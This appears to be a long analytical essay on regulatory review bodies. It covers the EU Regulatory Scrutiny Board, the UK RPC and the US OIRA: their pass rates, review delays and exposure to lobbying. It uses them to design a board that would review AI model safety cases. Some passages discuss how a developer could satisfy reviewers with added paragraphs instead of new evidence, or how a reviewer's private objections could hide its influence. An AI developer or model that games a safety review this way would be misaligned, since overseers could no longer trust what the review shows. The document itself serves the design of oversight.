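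A slightly higher pass mark can increase the number of documents that fail and also raise their average score. Suppose five documents score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two lowest fail. The failures average 1.5 and the passes average 4. If the Board also fails the document that scored 3, the failures average 2 and the passes 4.5, even though the documents are the same. The Board does not say that it raised its pass mark, and with so few documents the changes may be due to chance.

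In Britain, the trend depends on the starting year. The share of submissions that initially passed was 64% in both 2018–19 and 2019–20, then rose to 82% in 2020–21. It fell to 78%, 68% and 59% over the next three years and recovered to 70% in 2024–25. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) calls the change a "disappointing decline" and reports that the share of documents receiving a warning rose from 18% to 40% before falling to 29%. But its data begin in late 2020, during the best year of the longer series, and the pass rate improved slightly between 2018–19 and 2024–25.

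Still, parts of the assessments did get worse after 2021. The first-time pass rate had already dropped to 68% before the committee changed its criteria in September 2023, so the new criteria cannot explain the whole fall. The committee also compared its ratings from before April 2022 with those since April 2024. The share rated good or satisfactory fell from 84% to 71% for rationale and options, from 90% to 76% for cost-benefit analysis, and from 75% to 59% for wider impacts. It rose from 63% to 71% for monitoring and evaluation plans. If reviewers had become harsher in general, they would probably have marked those plans down too.

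Differences between departments are better evidence about authors, because one committee judges all departments by the same standard in the same period. In the 2026 figures, the committee rated 60% of first submissions from the housing ministry and 50% of those from the Home Office unfit. Transport did best, with one in seven rated unfit. Some departments made as few as five submissions, so a single document can move their rate by 20 points.

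Departments' rankings also change. In the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade shared first place, with 79% of its quality ratings good or satisfactory. In a ranking nine months later it was second from bottom, although that ranking covers a different period and partly different parts of the analysis. The housing ministry did badly in both rankings, which is more convincing than a poor result in either one alone.

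### Why nearly every document passes in the end

More than 30% of impact assessments fail the Regulatory Policy Committee's first review, and fewer than 5% fail at the final verdict. The committee says this improvement "reflects the value of independent scrutiny". That may well be right, but authors may instead have fixed only what the reviewer would grade, or reworded the document without improving the analysis. The reviewer may also be reluctant to reject the same assessment twice.

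The best evidence of real improvement comes from the RSB, which scores documents again after revision. Scores rose most for documents with a negative first opinion. By the time other Commission departments were formally consulted on the proposals, the average document had reached "acceptable", the middle step of a five-step scale. However, the Board is grading the response to its own advice, and some of the gain may come from how it selects documents for a second look. If reviewers' scores vary as much as the Mercatus graders' did, some documents fail partly because they got a harsh reading, and those would tend to score higher the second time even without revision.

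British figures give some support to the idea that authors concentrate on the parts of an assessment that determine its overall rating. Although 95% of the 122 assessments were eventually rated green, the committee rated 20% of the summaries of effects and 16% of the monitoring plans weak or very weak, meaning that they gave inadequate support for a decision. Neither of these ratings affects the color. Under the older criteria, too, an assessment could pass with serious weaknesses. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes Corporate Report for 2023-24* (2024), 72% of that year's impact assessments had at least one weak or very weak rating. Comparing the parts that don't affect the color before and after revision would help test the idea. If they improved as much as the parts that do, the authors were probably doing more than trying to get a green rating.

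Reluctance to block is the hardest explanation to test. The RSB has some reason to avoid a second negative opinion, because a vice-president of the Commission can override it. But after a first negative, the Commission's central secretariat also calls the departments and commissioners' offices concerned to a meeting about the faults, so most documents should improve anyway. In Britain, two or three of the red ratings went to departments that had published before review was complete, when a quiet warning was no longer possible. The committee is at least willing to give a red rating in public. A reviewer could check for reluctance by giving some revised documents to a colleague who has not seen the first version and does not know that it failed.

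Even if every revised document is better, the gap does not measure what would happen without a reviewer. Departments might check their own drafts more carefully if nobody else were going to, or they might stop checking them. The first-time pass rate already reflects any care authors take because they expect a review.

### Why OIRA hardly ever returns a rule

OIRA's nearest equivalent to a negative opinion is the public letter returning a rule to the agency. According to CRE (2002), an American advocacy group concerned with regulation, OIRA sent none from 1996 to 2000, then 14 between July 2001 and January 2002, under the Bush administration.

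The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* puts OIRA's workload at 500 to 700 significant rules a year since 1994. The five years without a letter would have included roughly 2,500 to 3,500 reviews. Even in the second half of 2001, OIRA returned only about 4% to 6% of the rules it reviewed, if the workload was normal. The burst did not last, and OIRA's archived list has no letters between one about tire pressure monitors in February 2002 and the next in October. Agencies may have learned what OIRA would reject, or OIRA may have gone back to settling matters privately.

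OIRA can object to a rule without sending a return letter. It can clear the rule on condition that the agency changes it, or encourage the agency to withdraw it, so five years without letters does not show that OIRA approved of everything. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2003 study by Congress's auditors, who found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of the 85 rules they examined. Its most common effect was on the explanatory text at the front of the rule, so its influence did not always extend to the policy. Return letters are also a poor measure of how many analyses were bad, since OIRA returns some rules for policy reasons.

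An AI reviewer that works closely with a developer could end up with a similar record. If it raises every objection in private and publishes only a final approval, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed a great deal or nothing.

### Why first drafts keep failing

The RSB failed 42% of first submissions in both 2016 and 2023. Between those years, departments could read its published opinions and ask for advice meetings before submitting. The RSB still found the same weak points as in earlier years: the problem definition, the options, the impact analysis and the comparison of options.

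One plausible explanation is that officials use the reviewer as an editor. A first failure does a department little harm, because few people outside it hear of the failure at the time. An official short of time can submit an unfinished draft, then fix the faults the reviewer lists. This would account for the steady rate of first failures and the high rate of later passes.

The RSB's reviews of evaluations of existing law offer a rough test of this theory. A negative opinion does not block an evaluation, so failure has even milder consequences than it does for an impact assessment. If mild consequences were the main cause, evaluations should fail more often. From 2017 to 2023 the Board failed 33% of evaluations (29 of 89) and 37% of impact assessments, which does not support the theory. But the two kinds of document differ in other ways, and evaluations got worse after this period. The Swedish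 Better Regulation Council's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) reports that their quality reached an all-time low in 2024.

Inexperience may also explain some of the failures. Sweden's committees of inquiry usually dissolve after reporting, so the people who receive the council's criticism rarely write another analysis together. Only about a third of their analyses pass, even though they often have a year or more to work. Permanent bodies have more chance to learn, but their results vary. In 2025, the Swedish Board of Agriculture passed 12 of 16 reviews, while the Agency for Marine and Water Management passed 3 of 10.

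Some faults are also outside the authors' control. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, points out that member governments or the European Parliament have often prescribed the preferred option before the analysis begins. Officials then have little reason to develop serious alternatives, and reviewers will probably mark them down for the same gap every time. The Commission has also kept adding subjects that an analysis must cover, from competitiveness to climate goals, so authors may have improved and still fallen short.

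Repeated faults would help tell these explanations apart. Suppose reviewers tell the chatbot's developer that its two-day trial is too short. If the next model's safety case rests on another two-day trial, with no new argument for it, inexperience no longer explains the fault well, and the developer is either relying on the reviewers to catch the problem or hoping they won't.

### Counts for a safety-case board

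A board reviewing safety cases would probably see only a few dozen a year, from a handful of companies. It should publish counts rather than percentages, since one case could change a company's percentage a lot. For each company, the board should report how many cases it received, how many it accepted at first submission, how many it accepted after revision, and how many it rejected or the company withdrew.

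The board should also count the models that a company released without submitting a case. The RPC publishes a statement when a bill reaches Parliament without a required impact assessment and opinion, and it listed 11 such statements in its report for 2024–25. The RSB's table of verdicts has no equivalent count, so it leaves out the eight packages of simplification proposals that, according to Bruegel, the Commission issued in 2025 without an impact assessment.

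A count of opinions should list separately those that identify faults but give no rating. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* (2026), for example, has "Not qualified" where the rating would normally be. Counting such opinions as passes would inflate the pass rate, and leaving them out would understate the total.

Verdicts alone won't show whether a revised case became sounder or only better written, so the board could also count the defeaters it raised and how the company dealt with each one. In the chatbot example, the company might answer the objection about the short trial by running a two-month trial, narrowing its claim to attackers who give up within days, or adding a paragraph arguing that two days are enough. Any of these might satisfy the board, but the first adds evidence, the second reduces what the company claims, and the third changes only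 the explanation. If companies answer most defeaters by adding paragraphs, a high final pass rate deserves less trust.

The board could check whether its standard has changed by mixing a few old cases into each year's work, with names and dates removed, and publishing how many verdicts changed. This would have helped in Sweden, where nobody can say exactly how much of the 20-point fall came from stricter reading. Reviewers may recognize old safety cases from their technical details, so the board would need to assign each one to people who had not worked on it.

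Publishing first-submission failures by company would make a careless draft more embarrassing, but it would also encourage companies to ask for an informal reading first, which would keep their real first failures out of the count. The RSB reports how many advice meetings it holds with departments, and it held 18 in 2023. A safety-case board should also report its advice meetings, and record which cases it discussed or read in draft before their first official submission.

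## Timing records: how review causes delay

OIRA rarely rejects a rule outright, but it can hold one for months. It logs when it receives each rule and when it finishes reviewing it, so researchers can measure its speed much more easily than its effect on quality. But much of the reviewing can happen before a rule officially arrives, and the log doesn't include that time.

### The 90-day clock

The deadlines come from President Clinton's 1993 order. Before then, outsiders could hardly tell which rules were under review or what OIRA had done to them, according to *20 Years of 12866* by the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors stronger regulation.

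OIRA has 90 calendar days from submission to review a rule, or 45 if it has already reviewed the information behind the rule and little has changed. The order is less clear about extensions. It lets the director of OIRA's parent office approve one extension of up to 30 days, but it also mentions extension "at the request of the agency head" without setting a length. Scholars quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars ACUS Recommendations to OIRA Fall Short* read this as a limit of 120 days in all. OIRA took it to mean that an agency head could ask for unlimited time, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules*, and apparently OIRA often asked agencies to make that request. Agencies have little reason to refuse because they will need OIRA's clearance for later rules.

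OIRA faces no penalty for finishing a review late, and the agency still can't publish the rule while it waits. OIRA can therefore block a rule for a long time without objecting to it.

### Copeland's study

In 2013 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises on government procedure, commissioned a study of these delays. Curtis Copeland, who had worked for Congress's auditors and its research service, wrote it. He analyzed OIRA's public records through June 2013 and interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously.

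ACUS's *Statement #18* (2013), which builds on the study, reports that reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. About four dozen of the reviews OIRA completed in 2013 had taken more than a year. The Regulatory Review reports that the number of agencies with an average above 90 days rose from two in 2011 to seven in 2012 and 17 in early 2013.

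In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Crews (2026) compiled later figures from the same public database. Crews writes for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, but the figures come from OIRA.

| Year | Reviews completed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 690 | 51 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
| 2015 | 415 | 88 |
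| 2016 | 623 | 80 |
| 2017 | 237 | 68 |
| 2018 | 360 | 67 |
| 2019 | 474 | 79 |
| 2020 | 669 | 70 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2022 | 485 | 73 |
| 2023 | 575 | 74 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* reports that 68 reviews took more than 90 days in 2010 and 133 did in 2012. Based on the totals in the table, the share of reviews that took this long rose from about 10% to 31%.

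The officials gave Copeland several explanations. Some people in the White House had worried about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year. Other agencies and White House offices were taking longer to comment on drafts. OIRA was reluctant to return rules, which would have required a public letter, so rules it would not clear stayed under review. Former OIRA officials, among others, suggested that the office had too few staff. Some interviewees complained that OIRA's analysts asked for more and more data with little supervision from their managers.

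Most of these people worked for the agencies whose rules were stuck, so they had reason to blame OIRA. The yearly averages only partly support the election explanation. Sitting presidents have won re-election three times since 1994, and each time the average review time rose in the election year and again the year after. The rises around the 1996 and 2004 elections were each between 4 and 11 days, but the average rose by 21 days in 2012 and by another 58 in 2013. If caution before an election was the main cause, the White House was far more cautious in 2012 than in 1996 or 2004.

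### Why clearing a backlog raises the average

OIRA's database reports the length of a review only once the review is over. Suppose OIRA finishes 50 ordinary rules a month, each after 50 days, while five difficult ones remain under review. The monthly average is 50 days because the five aren't counted. One month OIRA finishes those five, after 400 days each, along with 45 ordinary rules. The average rises to 85 days, although the office has dealt with its worst cases. An office could also keep its average low by never finishing the difficult rules.

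Some of the increase in 2013 happened this way. Howard Shelanski, who became head of OIRA that June, made old rules a priority. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) counted the rules still waiting, which gives a better picture. Between June 2013 and March 2014, the number under review fell from 141 to 105, and the number waiting more than a year fell from 38 to 21. Fourteen had waited over two years, and one of them, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal on reporting nanoscale materials, had waited more than three.

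Another solution is to track rules from their submission date. ACUS reports that only 10% of the rules submitted between September 2012 and February 2013 took more than six months to review. Of the reviews completed in the first half of 2013, whenever they began, nearly 30% had taken that long. Newer rules were moving faster, even as the average time for completed reviews peaked.

The number of pending rules can also fall because agencies give up on rules. Shaffer (2013), in *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting*, points out that agencies had withdrawn several of the long-delayed rules, including two EPA proposals on toxic chemicals. The improvement was also incomplete. Strauss (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and the Political Thumb*, quotes Copeland's later count from July 2014, when 44 of 119 pending rules had been at OIRA for more than 90 days.

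### Delay before the clock starts

These figures exclude informal review, in which OIRA reads and comments on a draft before the agency submits it. Officials told Copeland that these reviews had grown longer and often lasted months, in one case more than a year. This happened even to rules with deadlines set by Congress or a court. According to the Center for Effective Government, some officials said that they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and that OIRA sometimes gave it only if the agency accepted every change OIRA wanted. There was also some evidence that OIRA logged rules as received later than agencies had sent them.

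A rule that spends eight months in informal review and two days in formal review goes into the database as a two-day review, which lowers the average. Copeland found economically significant rules that OIRA had cleared within a day or two, presumably for this reason. Congress's auditors had already found during the Bush administration that one-day formal reviews could follow weeks or months of informal ones, according to a report quoted by POGO, a watchdog group. The 50-day average for earlier years is therefore also too low, by an unknown amount.

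OIRA completed 316 fewer reviews in 2012 than in 2011, a drop of 43%. Some of the missing rules were still under review, but only 141 were pending at OIRA in June 2013, so agencies had probably submitted fewer rules too. That fits Strauss's account, in which OIRA informally kept agencies from submitting some drafts before the election so that the review clocks would not start. It would also fit agencies choosing on their own to wait until after the election.

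Early contact is useful because an agency that learns of a serious gap in its cost estimate can fix it before building the rest of the analysis on that estimate. But agencies don't have to disclose changes they make to a rule during informal review, and some agency leaders refused to take part for that reason. The main problem for a study of delay is that the reviewer partly controls when the measurement begins.

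### Statement 18 and its effects

In Statement 18, adopted in December 2013, ACUS urged OIRA to keep to the order's time limits "whenever possible" and to coordinate with agencies before submission. It said the agency should decide when to submit, and the review period should start once the agency has sent a complete package. Other offices should get the draft promptly, with a timetable for comments. If OIRA cannot finish within a reasonable time, and in any case within 180 days, it should explain the delay publicly or return the rule. ACUS also called for more staff.

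The 180-day mark attracted the most criticism. Copeland's report had suggested public letters once a review passed 120 days, and the 1993 order contains no 180-day period. The Center for Progressive Reform warned that OIRA could use the new figure to excuse delay. It also complained that ACUS had rejected amendments that would have deleted phrases such as "whenever possible" and required OIRA to report on its timeliness every year. Strauss, a law professor who sat on an ACUS committee, notes that ACUS issued a "statement", which is weaker than its usual "recommendation", as it often did when addressing the White House. The President picks ACUS's governing council, which at the time included the current and previous general counsel of OIRA's parent office.

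The average review time fell to 88 days in 2015 and 80 in 2016, but Shelanski had started on the backlog months before ACUS acted, so the ACUS statement may have contributed little. The average has never returned to 50 days. The lowest since then was 59, in 2021, and in 2024 and 2025 it was about as high as in 2012, the year whose delays had caused the alarm.

### Do more staff make review faster?

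In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) tested the staffing explanation on more than 22,000 reviews. They found that reviews took longer when OIRA was short of staff and overworked. Politics also affected review times, but when OIRA's capacity was low, the White House was less able to speed up even the rules it cared about most.

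This is much broader evidence than Copeland's interviews, and it makes the staffing complaints more believable. Staffing is still partly a political choice, because presidents and Congress set OIRA's budget. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget Report*, OIRA's staff has shrunk by 33% since 1981, while the staff of regulatory agencies has grown by 96%. There are now nearly three times as many agency employees for each person at OIRA as in 1981.

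The number of rules per reviewer has not grown in step with review times. In Crews's figures, OIRA completed 2,523 reviews in 1991, at an average of 29 days, and 449 in 2025, at an average of 78. The 1993 order removed minor rules from review, so the remaining ones are harder on average. Even so, a board that divides its caseload by its staff will get a poor forecast of its review times.

### Shorter limits for deregulation

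On October 21, 2025, OIRA issued memorandum M-25-36, which set much shorter review limits for actions that remove or loosen rules. Review should normally take at most 28 days if the agency has to build a factual record, and at most 14 if it is repealing a rule it considers "facially unlawful", meaning that the conflict with the law is apparent from the legal texts. OIRA may take longer to review actions that are technically complex, deregulate whole sectors, or are likely to cause major litigation. The memorandum also describes the ordinary extension as a single 30-day period, which is closer to the critics' reading than OIRA's earlier practice was.

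OIRA justifies the limits with the theory of "ossification", which holds that agencies face so many procedures that they take years to act or stop trying. Delaying a repeal can be costly, since companies must keep obeying a rule that the government has decided to drop. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that formal OIRA review took only about 6% of total rulemaking time in most of the years it covers. At that share, a rulemaking with a 60-day review takes about 1,000 days, so cutting the review to 28 days would save roughly a month out of nearly three years. The memorandum probably saves more time by telling agencies to repeal facially unlawful rules without first asking for public comment and to presume that several consultation requirements do not apply.

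Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) argues that the short limits will give outsiders less time to meet with OIRA and other agencies less time to object. The law firm cites an EPA proposal on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. OIRA finished its review in far less than 90 days and canceled meetings that outsiders had already requested. The firm also expects agencies that skip public comment to be easier to challenge in court. An agency that loses such a challenge may gain very little from the time it saved.

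A more basic objection is that the limit depends on whether an action adds or removes regulation. Repealing a pollution standard means giving up its health benefits, which are as hard to estimate as they were when the agency adopted the standard. If longer review does improve analysis, as the scoring studies tentatively suggest, repeals will get less of that improvement. The exception for complex actions helps, but OIRA decides when to use it. The memorandum also encourages agencies to hold "early and substantive discussions" with OIRA, so some of the work may happen before the time limit starts.

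The yearly averages cannot yet show the limits' effect, because the memorandum covered only the last ten weeks of 2025. Economically significant reviews averaged 40 days that year, and other reviews averaged 89. OIRA may already have been speeding up its reviews of the administration's major deregulatory actions, but the averages do not separate repeals from new rules.

### What happened during the extra days?

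A rule's review time can include several kinds of waiting. An OIRA economist may be checking a cost estimate, another department may owe comments, or the agency may be rewriting a chapter. A political adviser may also be holding the rule until after an election. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark* criticizes OIRA for holding a proposal on workers' exposure to silica dust for over two and a half years. The dates establish the delay but don't show how much of that time anyone spent on the analysis.

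Researchers could look for an answer in the slowdown of 2012 and 2013 by scoring the analyses from those years and comparing them with earlier ones from the same agencies. If reviewers spent the extra months on the analysis, scores should have risen. Ellig and Fike's sample ends in 2010, so their results cannot answer the question.

The dates also cannot show how much of the delay was a political choice. Officials' accounts make it likely that some of it was, but don't include the number of days or the rules affected. A president is entitled to postpone a rule for political reasons, but when this happens during review, the delay looks like analysis and nobody has to defend the decision. Meanwhile the public cannot comment on the proposal, the agency's evidence gets older, and any hazard the rule addresses continues.

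### A clock for a safety-case board

A board that reviews safety cases should let the company decide when to submit, and should publish the submission date, as OIRA does in its public list of pending rules. The board could have five working days to say that a document is missing, after which the review clock would run from the day of submission. Without that limit, the board could delay the start by repeatedly calling the file incomplete. When it reads a case in draft, it should also record the date of its first comments, so that four months of informal review followed by ten days of formal review would not look like a ten-day review. If the model is still secret, the board can publish these dates at release.

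The deadline should depend on how much there is to check. The 1993 order's 45-day limit for reviewing largely unchanged information is a sensible precedent. A company that makes its chatbot faster and reuses an accepted safety case might get a short review if the change doesn't affect the safety argument, but one that removes a filter should get a full review. Commercial urgency and a government's enthusiasm for the product are poor reasons to shorten the deadline, because neither makes the argument easier to check.

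The board should record the days it spends on a review separately from the days it waits for the company. Suppose reviewers ask on day 20 why a two-day trial is long enough to show that the model wouldn't help a patient attacker, and the company answers on day 50. If the review takes 70 days, 30 of them were spent waiting for the company. Publishing both numbers would make it harder for either side to blame the other for its own delays. The board should also publish the age of every pending case, since the average time for completed reviews leaves out cases that are stuck.

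If a review runs late, the board should say why at the deadline and name who has to act next. "We are waiting for the raw trial results" and "our only virologist is on another case" call for different remedies. Readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that the case is "complex". A record of repeated delays for lack of experts would also give the board evidence that it needs a larger budget. OIRA's log has never provided such evidence.

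The board should also have to publish an opinion at the deadline, based on the evidence it has, that lists the defeaters the company has answered and those still open. This would be better than treating a late review as approval, which could reward a company for answering slowly, or as refusal, which would let the board block a model by doing nothing, much as OIRA can block a rule. In the chatbot example, the board might accept the evidence about amateurs who give up within days but find that the company has not supported its claim about anyone more patient. Whoever has the power to delay the release could then weigh that gap against the disadvantages of waiting, and would have to take responsibility for the decision.

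## Meeting logs and draft comparisons: who influences the reviewer?

OIRA's log of its meetings with outsiders shows who lobbied on a rule. The agency's original draft becomes available once the rule is published, and comparing the two shows what changed during review. Researchers can combine these records to test whether rules that attract more lobbying change more during review. Their main concern is capture, in which a public body or reviewer comes to favor the interests of those it oversees or of a well-organized group.

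### Comparing drafts

*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) was the first large study of this kind. Earlier researchers had used OIRA's own yes-or-no record of whether a rule changed, which doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. Haeder and Yackee compared each draft with the published rule using plagiarism-detection software. The software ignored minor changes in punctuation, formatting and order, and scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 100 (completely different).

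The study covered final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. By the final-rule stage, an agency has already responded to public comments, so later changes probably come from the review. Outside groups lobbied OIRA on 126 of the 1,526 rules, or 8%. Missing data reduced the sample to 1,515 rules, 119 of them lobbied. The lobbied rules changed by 18 points on average, but half of them changed by 11 or less.

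Lobbyists choose which rules to target, which complicates the comparison. A costly pollution rule may attract twenty groups and also need heavy editing, even if nobody at OIRA listens to the groups. Haeder and Yackee therefore used a two-stage selection model. The first stage estimates how likely each of the 1,515 rules was to attract lobbying, given its economic importance, deadlines, review time and department. The second stage uses only the 119 lobbied rules to estimate how the amount of changed text varied with the lobbying, controlling for factors such as the rule's length and how often OIRA had reviewed it. It also corrects for the possibility that lobbied rules were unusual to begin with.

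Each row of the table comes from a separate version of the model. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Lobbying during review | Extra change in the text, in points | Standard error | Average per lobbied rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional interest group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Each additional lobbying firm | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Each meeting with only industry groups present | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
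| Each meeting with only public interest groups present | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

Rules that more groups lobbied on changed more, by about 0.6 points per group. Haeder and Yackee illustrate this with twenty groups, which would add about 12 points, but the average lobbied rule attracted fewer than six. Those groups account for about 3 of the 18 points by which the average rule changed, so most of the editing had other causes even if lobbying caused all 3.

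The selection model addresses why groups lobbied on a rule at all, but not why one rule attracted twenty groups and another only one. The most contested rules may also need the most rewriting. Haeder and Yackee acknowledge that the association they found may not be causal.

### Business and public interest groups

The evidence is weaker than it sounds for their most striking conclusion, that rules changed more when only business groups lobbied and that public interest groups had no such effect. The estimate for public interest groups is larger than the one for business, but it is very uncertain because those groups rarely met OIRA on their own. The averages in the table imply about 28 such meetings in the sample, against about 194 with only industry present. The true effect of a public interest meeting could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 11 points. So the data show that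 business lobbied far more often, but not that OIRA paid more attention to business at each meeting.

These figures also count meetings, not rules on which only one side lobbied. If three companies and three environmental groups each met OIRA separately about the same rule, those meetings would be counted as three industry-only and three public-interest-only, although the lobbying was evenly divided. Haeder and Yackee also compared rules lobbied by only one type of group with rules lobbied by a mixture, and found no significant difference. They suggest this was because the test combined business-only rules with public-interest-only ones. But public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, so including them can hardly have affected the result much.

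One case illustrates what influence might look like. Before the Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption for certain inhalers that used ozone-depleting chemicals, drug industry groups met OIRA, and one left a document asking for more time for a common asthma drug. The final rule gave the drug an extra year. No public interest group lobbied on the rule, but the extra year may have benefited patients who needed time to switch, as well as the manufacturer.

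In the other case, the union of Social Security judges opposed a rule that would have taken control of hearing schedules away from the judges and set a minimum yearly caseload. After review, the rule made the scheduling program a three-year pilot and no longer included the minimum. The union may have had a good argument. This appears to be the rule whose impact analysis got the lowest Mercatus grade for 2008.

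In later work, described in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, Haeder and Yackee counted nearly 800 meetings on 315 rules from the same period. They found that industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of the attendance. The Department of Education's rule on whether career training leads to "gainful employment" had the most meetings, with 43 different groups attending 17 meetings.

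They also tested whether OIRA moderates agencies with strong political leanings, which would mean changing the rules of very liberal and very conservative agencies more than those of agencies near the center. Instead, OIRA was more likely to change rules from liberal agencies such as the EPA, and changed them more heavily, under both George W. Bush and Obama. Rules did not change more when the agency's politics differed from the President's. This suggests a tendency at OIRA that does not depend on who is president. But the EPA also writes many of the most expensive rules, which any reviewer would examine closely.

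### Whether review favors weaker rules

A 30-point change in Haeder and Yackee's scores could mean that a rule became stricter, weaker or just clearer. *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (Bagley and Revesz, 2006) argues that the changes mostly weaken rules. It cites a 2003 study by Congress's auditors, who examined one year of reviews and identified 17 rules that had changed significantly, 14 of them from the EPA. Of the EPA rules, six lost provisions or had them delayed, four moved toward cheaper options, three needed new cost or benefit calculations, and none became stricter.

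A fair reviewer could produce the same record if agencies usually proposed rules that were too strict. Bagley and Revesz reply that nobody has shown that agencies do this. Industry lobbies agencies too, and an official who fears being overruled has reason to propose a milder rule. Bagley and Revesz also cite David Driesen, who analyzed the same rules and found that OIRA never pushed for a stricter version, even when benefits far exceeded costs. His finding is better evidence of bias than the count of weakened rules, though it covers only one year under one president.

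They also argue that OIRA hardly examines deregulation. In 2002 the EPA relaxed the rules on when old power plants and factories that upgraded their equipment had to install modern pollution controls. It said the change would not harm the environment and was too small to require a full cost-benefit analysis. OIRA asked for a fuller analysis, the EPA replied that it lacked the data, and OIRA gave up. Most of the state officials who answered a survey by Congress's auditors expected emissions to rise. In 2025 OIRA made a similar difference in treatment official policy by setting shorter time limits for reviewing deregulatory actions.

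Their most important complaint concerns rules that agencies never write. In its first two decades under the Clean Air Act, the EPA added only seven substances to its list of hazardous air pollutants. Congress lost patience in 1990 and listed 189 itself. OIRA had no regular way to ask why an agency was doing nothing. From 2001 it sent "prompt letters" suggesting action, such as labeling trans fats in food, but only 14 in four years. It also collected suggestions for cutting or loosening rules, and received 189 proposed changes in 2004 alone. With 22 people reviewing about 600 rules a year, OIRA had little time to look for rules that agencies hadn't written.

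Revesz later defended OIRA as its head, but in 2006 he was closer to its critics. Even then, he and Bagley wanted to reform central review, mainly so that it would coordinate agencies better.

In *The Case for Abolishing Centralized White House Regulatory Review*, Rena Steinzor goes further and proposes ending White House review of individual rules. The President would control policy by choosing and, if necessary, dismissing agency heads, and the White House's Domestic Policy Council would handle questions that involve several agencies. Steinzor, then president of the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that review costs lives by delaying and weakening protections and demoralizes the civil servants who write them. But she also blames regulatory failures on low budgets, outdated laws and the loss of experienced staff, and abolishing review would fix none of these. It would also leave an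 agency's analysis without an outside reader before publication, and the scoring studies suggest that such a reader does some good.

### Two defenses of OIRA

Livermore and Revesz argue in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013) that central review can protect against capture. An oil company deals with the EPA year after year, so it keeps benefiting from the time it spends cultivating officials there. OIRA reviews rules on everything from refineries to hospital payments, so the same effort there benefits the company less. OIRA also consults other agencies, whose officials have different interests, and it uses cost-benefit analysis, a common method that includes effects on people who never ask for a meeting. Livermore and Revesz add that presidents have traditionally chosen OIRA heads with few ties to particular interest groups.

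Lobbying firms weaken this argument, which is mostly about incentives. A firm that represents an oil company in March and a hospital chain in June can build its relationship with OIRA all year. Haeder and Yackee's estimate of about two points of extra change per lobbying firm is consistent with this, although clients may hire firms for the most contested rules.

Livermore and Revesz agree that OIRA's neglect of inaction is a serious flaw, because an industry that has captured an agency may want it to do nothing. They propose that OIRA review petitions for new rules that an agency has denied or left unanswered. They explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* that this would let OIRA find important gaps without giving it the power to set every agency's agenda. It would also make use of what people outside government know. But groups with lawyers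 would probably file the best petitions, so OIRA would still hear less from people who are not organized.

Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, rejects the usual picture of it more completely in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*. He describes the office mainly as a coordinator that gathers what other departments know. The Department of Energy might point out that an EPA rule threatens the electricity supply, or the Justice Department might warn that a provision is illegal. Sunstein says that most of the office's work is of this kind, that costs and benefits are usually not the main issue, and that long delays usually mean departments still disagree.

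Sunstein also thinks critics exaggerate the importance of meetings, which OIRA grants to everyone who asks. He could not recall a meeting that produced entirely new information, because the useful points were nearly always in the public comments already. A meeting could still help by drawing attention to one problem and a practical way to fix it.

Sunstein considers a subtler danger, which he calls "epistemic capture". Officials who hear mostly from one side may come to share its view, even without favors or bad faith. He doubts that this happens at OIRA, because its officials get only a small part of their information from meetings. His account is valuable because few people have seen so many reviews, but he is defending his own office and calls the account impressionistic. An official whose views had gradually shifted this way would also be unlikely to notice.

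His account is compatible with much of what Haeder and Yackee found. A difficult rule may attract both lobbyists and objections from other departments, and the objections may cause most of the changes. But coordination also gives lobbyists another way to influence the rule. A company that fails to persuade the EPA can take its case to the Department of Energy, whose comments then reach OIRA as the view of a government department. Neither the meeting log nor the comparison of drafts would show where the argument came from.

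### OIRA's two jobs

OIRA checks whether an agency's analysis is sound and makes sure that the rule fits the President's policies. A president needs somebody to do the second job, but having both jobs gives OIRA a reason to distort the analysis.

Suppose an agency finds that a strict limit on a chemical would bring net benefits of $500 million a year, and a weak limit $200 million. The White House prefers the weak limit because it has promised not to burden the industry. It could publish the agency's figures and explain why it chose the weak limit, but it would be more convenient for OIRA to question the estimate of lives saved until the weak limit appeared better. The published analysis would then support the policy, and a scorer might give the agency credit for choosing the option with the greatest net benefits.

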